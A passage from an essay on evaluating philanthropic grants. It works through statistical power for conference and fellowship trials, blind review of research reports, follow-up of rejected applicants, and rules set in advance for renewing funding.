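Organisers can also randomise introductions. They could list pairs of attendees who ought to meet, book meetings for a random half of the pairs, and check 18 months later which pairs have worked together. Suppose 2% of pairs would work together anyway and a booked meeting raises this to 5%. Detecting that difference would take about 590 pairs in each half. A 400-person conference could supply them if each attendee appeared in six pairs. In practice the test would need somewhat more pairs, because the same people appear in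 several pairs and some pairs will meet without a booking. The test measures the effect of the introductions but does not show whether the conference as a whole was worth holding.

### Why one event is too small

Suppose a conference admits 100 people and refuses 100 similar ones, and attending doubles the chance of entering the field from 2% to 4%. On average, four people from the first group and two from the second would enter the field. The 95% interval around that two-point difference runs from about −3 to +7 points.

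This comparison couldn't reliably distinguish a conference that had no effect from one that doubled the rate. If it had no effect and the rate was 3% in both groups, the admitted group would still finish at least two ahead about a quarter of the time. If it doubled the rate, the refused group would still do at least as well as the admitted group about a quarter of the time.

The next table gives the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

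| Entry rate without the event | Entry rate with it | People needed in each group | Events with 100 admitted and 100 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,830 | 39 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 12 |
| 2% | 6% | 380 | 4 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 | 1 |

If a lottery assigns only 20 of the 100 places among 40 borderline applicants, each event adds 20 people to each group. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would then take 57 events. A single conference organiser will never run that many, but a funder that pays for dozens of events could require all of them to record the same outcome in the same way. Looking up all 2,280 people at 15 minutes each would take 570 hours, about a third of one person's working year.

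The last row is closer to a research fellowship, where many applicants would enter the field anyway and the effect may be large. A programme the size of MATS, with about 120 fellows per cohort, might get an answer from one or two rounds. Funders who want to run a first trial should therefore start with fellowships.

Surveys of attitudes have the same difficulty. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural* reports a survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organise EAGxAustralia 2023. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months after it, and found no change in behaviour. But they compared only about 40 attendees with about 40 people who hadn't attended, and the second group was less involved in effective altruism to begin with. A commenter calculated that a study of that size had a 23% chance of detecting a small difference like the one they seemed to observe,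 and that raising this to 80% would take about 200 people in each group. The study is therefore weak evidence that the conference had no effect.

Published power calculations can also be wrong. The registration of the African trial (Adhar and Poensgen 2024, *The Myth of Meritocracy*) states that 150–200 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 90% power. By the standard formula, the smallest effect that even 200 people could detect with that power is about 0.46 standard deviations.

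Measuring job applications instead of career changes would allow a smaller study, because applications are more common, but the results could mislead. In the African trial, among candidates suited to a master's degree, the programme produced more applications and more offers but no more enrolments, because most of the offers came without funding. A conference could similarly increase job applications without increasing career changes if there are too few jobs.

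### Checking a research grant

The foundation can ask two or three specialists to judge the laboratory's final report without telling them who wrote it or who paid for the work. It should include reports from similar projects it didn't fund, so the reviewers can compare them. Reviewers in a small field will sometimes guess the author, and the foundation can ask them to say when they have.

The foundation should then find out who uses the work. Citing a paper takes almost no effort or money, so the foundation should look for uses that require more, such as another laboratory running the sensor on its own samples. It can ask those users what they would have done without the work.

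The rejected applicants are the most informative group, and few funders follow them. Suppose the Alignment Project looked up its 41 unfunded finalists after two years and found that 16 had gone ahead anyway. That would be 39%, with an interval of about 24% to 54%. The worked example had no such data, so its 60% chance that nobody else would fund the research was an assumption. The 39% would probably be a little low for the 60 winners, since applicants with stronger proposals find other money more easily. Comparing the quality of the two groups' later work is harder, because with 60 and 41 projects the funder could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more in the share that succeed.

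### Deciding in advance when to renew

Before paying a grant, the foundation should write down what would make it fund the work again, because by the time the results arrive it will know the people involved and will not want to disappoint them.

For a yearly conference, the 18-month results arrive after the second one has taken place, so the foundation could make second-year funding depend on whether the organisers attracted the people they promised and collected the follow-up data. Third-year funding could depend on how many attendees entered the field.

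Using the forecast of five entrants as the only cut-off for the third year would end one in ten conferences whose true entry rate is 2%, which is too many. A better rule is to renew if there are five or more entrants, stop if there is one or none, and otherwise run the conference again and add the two years' entrants together. This would immediately stop only about 0.3% of conferences with a 2% rate, and about 41% of those with a 0.5% rate.

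The foundation could fund the second year of the sensor project only if the device has detected a test virus in sewage from a working plant by month 12. If the laboratory shows that the method can't work and publishes the reason, the foundation should end the project but welcome another application. Otherwise, laboratories will learn to hide failures until the last payment.

The foundation also needs to explain good results before it renews a grant. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a cash-transfer programme in Nigeria that turned out about twice as cost-effective as expected. Part of the gain came from spreading fixed costs over more people, which should last. Another part came from a fall in the Nigerian currency, which made each dollar go further but which neither GiveWell nor the programme caused.

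Someone other than the original grantmaker should score the results on a date set when the grant is made, even if the grantee isn't asking for more money. The foundation may still want to break its own rule, for example if the conference brought only one person into the field but that person has started a vaccine laboratory. It should then record the reason before it pays, so that whoever reviews the next grant can see how often it has made exceptions.
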